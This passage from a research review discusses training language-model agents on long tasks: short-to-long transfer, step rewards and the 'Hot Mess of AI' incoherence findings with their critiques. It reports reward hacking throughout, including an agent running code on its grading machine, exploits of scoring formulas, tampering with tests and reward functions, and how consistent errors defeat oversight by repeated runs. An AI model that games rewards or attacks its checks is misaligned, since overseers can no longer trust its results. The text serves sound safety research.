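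More capable agents have also attacked their graders. In an earlier version of the *Incident-Arena* tasks, an agent exploited a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine. It is harder to tell how much of this behaviour comes from outcome-based training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that developers keep the training recipes of frontier models secret, so outsiders cannot isolate the effect of reward.

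### Training on short tasks and running on long ones

Even if chaos limits training on long rollouts, developers may not need a training signal that spans thousands of steps, because behaviours learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that policies that generalize in this way exist for tasks in which an agent must reach a given goal. Roughly, the agent must act the same way whether it receives the final goal or a waypoint on the route to it.

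Sinha and colleagues emphasize that small improvements on single steps can also matter a great deal over long tasks. If errors are independent, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9 percent increases that to 693 steps.

However, errors are often not independent. Before training, the model in *h1* solved 83 percent of single mathematics problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69 percent of chains of two, but it solved only 35 percent. Training on single problems raised accuracy on chains of two to 39 percent and did not improve accuracy on longer chains. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four, which the model had not yet trained on, from 6.7 to 15.6 percent. Training only on chains of five failed because successes were too rare.

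He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry when models had to update data structures such as lists and search trees. Models trained on single operations improved little on sequences of operations. Models trained on sequences of 5 to 10 operations did much better on sequences of up to 30, and they kept or improved their accuracy on single operations. When a task branched into several calculations that the model had to merge later, training on single operations barely helped, and even models trained on sequences lost accuracy sharply as length increased. So models seem to need some practice in carrying results forward, though not necessarily on sequences as long as those they will face.

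In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of task length by building tasks that had the same decision rules and differed only in the number of actions. Increasing the length was enough to make training severely unstable, which they attribute to exploration and credit assignment. Reducing the horizon stabilized training, and the resulting models also did better on longer versions of the tasks.

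Training seems to transfer to much longer tasks only when each part of the long task resembles a short one. *Reasoning Cache* trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a budget of 16,000 tokens. The model periodically summarizes its reasoning, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Its accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 40 to nearly 70 percent as its budget grew to about 512,000 tokens, 32 times the training budget.

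In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, a small model that had learned four-step tasks completed none of 20 tasks with 16 steps. After a similar change, which left only the data relevant to the next action in the prompt, the same model completed 18 of the 20. But the evaluation program selected that data for the model, help that a real agent would not have.

Some behaviours can only be learned from long tasks. A ten-step task can't teach an agent to recover from a mistake it made 300 steps earlier. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained terminal agents on recorded examples and varied how much text each example covered. Lengthening the examples, up to about 12,000 tokens, increased the number of runs in which the agent recovered from an error and succeeded. Going to 16,000 tokens raised that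 number only from 82 to 83, while successes without a recovery fell from 29 to 27 and successful runs became longer. The study suggests that the agents had become too persistent.

Short tasks can therefore teach much of what a long task needs, so there is less reason to carry a training signal through thousands of steps. Unwanted habits learned on short tasks, including gaming the reward, may also carry over to long ones.

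### Rewarding steps as well as outcomes

Another approach is to reward individual steps, so that fewer actions separate a decision from its reward. In the 2026 paper *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, a small model trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded at 76.7 percent of short household tasks and 53.5 percent of long ones. GRPO often credited a correct action in one rollout and penalized the same action in the same situation in another, depending on what the agent did later. Rewarding milestones improved on GRPO by a relative 26 to 74 percent, with larger gains on longer tasks.

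Step rewards can also help when exploration never succeeds. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) used one reference solution per problem to reward segments of a model's work. This led to progress on extremely hard mathematics problems where outcome rewards alone had produced none. The method only works on problems that somebody has already solved.

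An agent rewarded for each step may learn to earn higher step rewards without doing the whole task better. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. A second model judged each turn, and a third scored much of the finished work. At first, the step rewards improved the agent's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, it reasoned excessively and repeated tool calls, so its step rewards kept rising while its completion rate and final scores fell.

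Fading out the step rewards between updates 20 and 30 preserved the early benefits. On the longest type of task, which averaged more than 60 turns under outcome-only training, the score was 0.201 with outcome rewards alone, 0.239 with permanent step rewards and 0.293 with fading ones. On the three shorter types, fading rewards improved on the outcome-only score by at most 10 percent, and permanent ones did worse than outcome rewards alone. The exact size of the gain on the longest type is uncertain because it had only 26 test tasks and model judges alone determined its final score.

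*ScalePRM* (2025) found that small changes in the scoring formula produced opposite exploits. When the average step score counted towards the reward, models padded their solutions with extra steps. When the formula divided by the number of steps without a suitable penalty, models put the whole solution into a single step.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a condition for avoiding such conflicts. Every action that is best for the total of future step rewards must also be best for the final outcome. One way to meet it is *potential-based shaping*, which rates each state and rewards the change in rating. An agent that returns to an earlier state gains nothing overall, because the changes cancel out. If all final states have a rating of zero and there is no discounting, these rewards add up to the same total for every rollout from a given start, so they can't change which behaviour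 is best. This also means they have no effect under plain GRPO, which uses only the total, but they help methods that credit each action with the rewards that follow it.

A judge that scores individual steps is limited, like a critic, by the information it receives. But if it recognizes that deleting a backup is dangerous, it can penalize the deletion immediately in every rollout where it happens. This provides a frequent signal about a harm that would otherwise almost never appear in training, which is a larger benefit than reducing the number of steps between an action and its signal.

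### *The Hot Mess of AI*

Outcome-based training can fail to produce an agent that consistently does the right thing, and the remaining failures can take two forms. The agent may pursue the wrong thing consistently, or it may behave erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the proportion by running the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error:

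error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average result, and variance is the spread around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error.

If a coding agent passes a test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed test would pass on an independent second attempt. Hägele and colleagues used this squared error for SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and a similar split of the model's probabilities for multiple-choice questions.

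Their main finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions, which held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent usually can't average over actions it can't undo.

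In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate an optimizer minimizing a simple loss. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

To explain these results, Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is a dynamical system, and that it is very hard to make such a system optimize a fixed goal. They say optimizers have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would practically never be one. They also argue that variance tends to accumulate over a rollout unless something corrects it, but acknowledge that they did not test these mechanisms.

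The reported accumulation doesn't require chaos, because independent noise at each step also adds up. The repeated runs used different random draws, so the results don't show that small differences grow exponentially.

Critics have objected to the definition of incoherence, the inference from length and the theory. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, notes that a model with almost no errors can score as highly incoherent, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. On pass-or-fail tests, an agent that passes each one 99.9 percent of the time does have an error-incoherence of 0.999. The post also argues that coherence stayed level or improved with model size in most of the experiments. In a reply, a member of the research team agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications and suggested the narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency".

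The same post quotes a rebuttal of the "measure zero" argument, written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5: systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet training finds them because it doesn't pick systems at random. The rebuttal seems right. Whether training produces systems that coherently pursue a goal depends on whether the training signal favours them, and developers select for such systems when they reward success on long tasks.

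*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. On many questions, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whatever the model. A run may also be long because something went wrong early, in which case its length would be a symptom of inconsistency rather than the cause.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that that paper's measure mixes agents that lose track of early information, agents that don't look for information they need, and agents with badly calibrated values. The post proposes repeating the missing information just before the decision to see which failures disappear, but doesn't report running this test. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes failures on long tasks as often systematic. Results can still be inconsistent, because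 an agent may forget its instructions in a typical way but only in some runs.

### Long-range goals, on purpose and by accident

Inconsistent and consistent failures need different kinds of oversight. If failures are mostly inconsistent, overseers can catch many of them by repeating a task and comparing the results, and can limit the damage by restricting actions that the agent can't undo. Comparing results doesn't work for consistent errors, because if an agent has learned to tamper with tests, every copy may do so and the results will agree. Hägele and colleagues conclude that reward hacking and badly specified goals deserve relatively more attention. They expect that if the specified objective is poor, errors in it will dominate as models become more capable.

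Developers would find it hard to train a model to have a specific long-range goal, such as concern for what happens to a user's data a year later, by rewarding outcomes alone, because the benefit comes after the rollout ends or too rarely to detect. They can get further by rewarding individual steps or training on examples, to the extent that the judge or the examples cover the right situations.

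Long-range goals may be easier to acquire by accident than to train deliberately, because developers need one particular goal, while an accident could produce any of the many goals that score equally well in training. If a harmful goal earns the same return as a harmless one, the training signal neither favours nor removes it. A weak signal therefore makes it harder to correct bad traits as well as to teach good ones.

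The abilities that such a goal would need, including planning, persistence and recovery from errors, affect the return on almost every long task, so training can strengthen them without any signal about what the agent will use them for. In the experiment by Denison and colleagues, a habit of gaming extended to tampering with a reward function, which nobody had trained, but this is still a short-range act. None of these experiments measured whether an agent had acquired a goal that extended beyond its training rollouts.
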